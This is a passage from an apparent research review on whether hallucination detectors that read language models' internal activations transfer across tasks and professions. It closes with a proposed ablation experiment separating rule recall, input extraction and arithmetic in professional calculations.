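The same is true of Vaddi and Vaddi's legal and financial tasks. A kidney function estimate and a financial ratio could easily have more in common than these two tasks do. The study did not test medicine. It counts any wrong answer as a hallucination, so its detectors can't distinguish inventions from other errors. Its models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than some of the models in other studies.

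### Is there a common signal of truth?

Detectors transfer better when the format stays the same. Cavus and colleagues used short open questions from trivia, biomedicine and general web searches. A detector trained on trivia had an AUROC of 0.868 on the biomedical questions, and one trained on web questions had 0.809. The second result is surprising because the neurons selected for web questions and for biomedical questions did not overlap.

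This is probably because many neurons carry similar information and the method picks among them almost arbitrarily. Of the 22 neurons that Cavus and colleagues selected, 19 correlated above 0.7 with a neuron that the method left out. Two detectors can therefore use completely different neurons to read the same signal. Transfer was much weaker in the other direction, though, from biomedicine to trivia, with an AUROC of only 0.626.

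*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) offers better evidence for separate signals. Its detectors read a model's whole internal vector at the end of its answer instead of selected neurons. Detectors trained on different sets of factual questions worked on one another's questions. Those trained on biomedical questions or arithmetic word problems mostly did not work on other tasks, and training on every task except the one being tested did not fix this. These tasks are closer to professional calculation than Vaddi and Vaddi's because they include both medicine and arithmetic. But the arithmetic problems differ from the factual questions in format as well as subject.

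A detector of this kind is itself a vector, and Azizian and colleagues found that most pairs pointed in very different directions. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, object that the usual measure of direction, cosine similarity, is misleading. It treats all dimensions equally, although a model's internal vectors hardly vary in most of them. For detectors *a* and *b*, they use

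*a*ᵀΣ*b* ÷ √(*a*ᵀΣ*a* × *b*ᵀΣ*b*)

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the data vary in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. This equals the correlation between the scores that the two detectors give to the same data. For example, the detectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their ordinary cosine similarity is 0. If the first dimension has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, and the two are unrelated, the new measure is (100 − 1) ÷ (100 + 1) = 0.98. The detectors give almost the same scores.

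In Ying and colleagues' tests, this measure explained 98% of the variation in how well detectors transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. This result counters only the geometrical part of the argument for separate signals, because Azizian and colleagues also found that their detectors did not work on other tasks.

Ying and colleagues worked mainly with a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, and found more transfer. Detectors trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked on the other four. Nearly all of them failed when the model changed its answer to agree with a user, but a detector trained on all the kinds of data together worked on these answers too. Ying and colleagues therefore argue that a failure to transfer doesn't prove that no general signal exists, because a detector trained on a single field may miss it.

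Azizian and colleagues also found that one detector trained on all tasks did almost as well as separate ones, but they drew the opposite conclusion. In their tests, adding up the separate detectors worked about equally well, which they would expect if the signals were independent. If one signal marks errors in medicine and another marks errors in law, a detector that adds the two can find both. Joint training can therefore succeed whether or not the fields share a signal.

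Ying and colleagues then added these vectors to a smaller model's internal activity to try to change its behaviour. The single-field vectors mostly made the model slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the general vector made it slightly worse. A general signal may therefore be useful for monitoring a model even if it doesn't affect whether the model's answers are true.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also provides evidence for a common signal. Detectors trained on simple factual statements generally did better on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, than detectors trained on MMLU itself. A detector can therefore fail because its training examples were poor, even when it is tested on the field it was trained on.

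Poulis and colleagues found a division more relevant to calculation when they traced how early in Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers a detector could separate true statements from false ones. It could do so almost perfectly by layer 4 for facts about cities, but only much later for equations such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48". Statements that required counting, such as how many of five cities are in Germany, resembled the equations, although they were also about cities. The type of task seems to have mattered more than the subject. If this also holds for professional work, looking up a poverty level and recalling a kidney equation may have more in common than a lookup and a calculation in the same tax return.

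None of these studies can settle whether the failures share a cause, because several causes can produce the same internal signal. A missing formula and a dropped carry can both make a model uncertain, so a detector of uncertainty would flag both errors. Different signals don't prove different causes either. To tell whether the cause is shared, researchers need to change one step of the calculation at a time.

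### The missing experiment

Researchers have removed individual steps in separate tests, most thoroughly for clinical calculators. No test has yet removed the same steps in the same way across professions, using the same models. Such a test could use 200 new cases for each of four types of calculation: estimated kidney function, workplace injury compensation, financial ratios and beam stresses. The rules should need similar numbers of inputs and operations, and the records should be of similar length. Each component would then have two versions.

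| Component | The model does the work | The researchers supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The model recalls the formula or table | The prompt contains it, in the correct version |
| Inputs | The model finds them in the record | The prompt lists them with units and dates, among some irrelevant values |
| Arithmetic | The model writes the full expression and works out the result | The model writes the full expression and a program works out the result |

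The inputs include irrelevant values because listing only the right ones would give away part of the rule. The model writes the expression in both versions of the arithmetic because writing code can also help a model organise its inputs. The program should run every time, since models don't always use a tool they have.

There are eight combinations of these versions, so four professions with 200 cases each require 6,400 answers per model. If the steps are independent, the accuracy of the model's recall is

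success with only the rule missing ÷ success with everything supplied

and the same calculation works for the inputs and the arithmetic. Suppose a model gets 57% of cases right when it has to recall the rule and 95% when it has everything. Its recall is then 0.57 ÷ 0.95 = 60% accurate. Unlike the fall in failures, this ratio doesn't depend on how well the model extracts the inputs, so it allows a fairer comparison between professions. The other combinations would show whether the steps really are independent. If supplying the rule helps much more when the model also has to find the inputs, for example, the rule is probably helping with extraction too.

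If recalling the rule were the weakest step in all four professions, and supplying it removed most of the failures in each, poor recall would be a shared cause. If the weakest step were recall in medicine but extraction in finance, neither could be a shared cause. If a model still failed often with everything supplied, that would point to a cause outside these three steps, such as misreporting a correct result.

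Two additions would test for fabrication. First, researchers would remove a necessary input from each record and count how often the model invents it, requests it or states an assumption. Second, they would ask a question about the same record that needs no calculation, such as when a measurement was taken, both when the record contains the answer and when it doesn't. If models invented missing facts equally often in both kinds of task, the need to calculate would not be the cause.

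With 200 cases per profession, the margin of error for a single comparison would be about 10 percentage points when half the answers are right, or less if the researchers compare answers to the same case. That precision is enough to detect a cause that accounts for most failures, but not to rank several small ones. Professionals would have to check the answer key independently, because researchers have found many errors in existing keys. The researchers should also mark every answer twice, once with the profession's own tolerance and once with a common tolerance, such as 1%. Otherwise, a strict rule about cents could make finance look harder than engineering.

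The same cases would allow a fairer test of hallucination neurons, because the format would be identical in all four professions and the researchers would know which step had failed in each answer. They could train a detector on recall errors in medicine, then test it on recall errors in finance and arithmetic errors in medicine. If it worked better on the recall errors in finance, the signal would depend on which step failed rather than on the profession.
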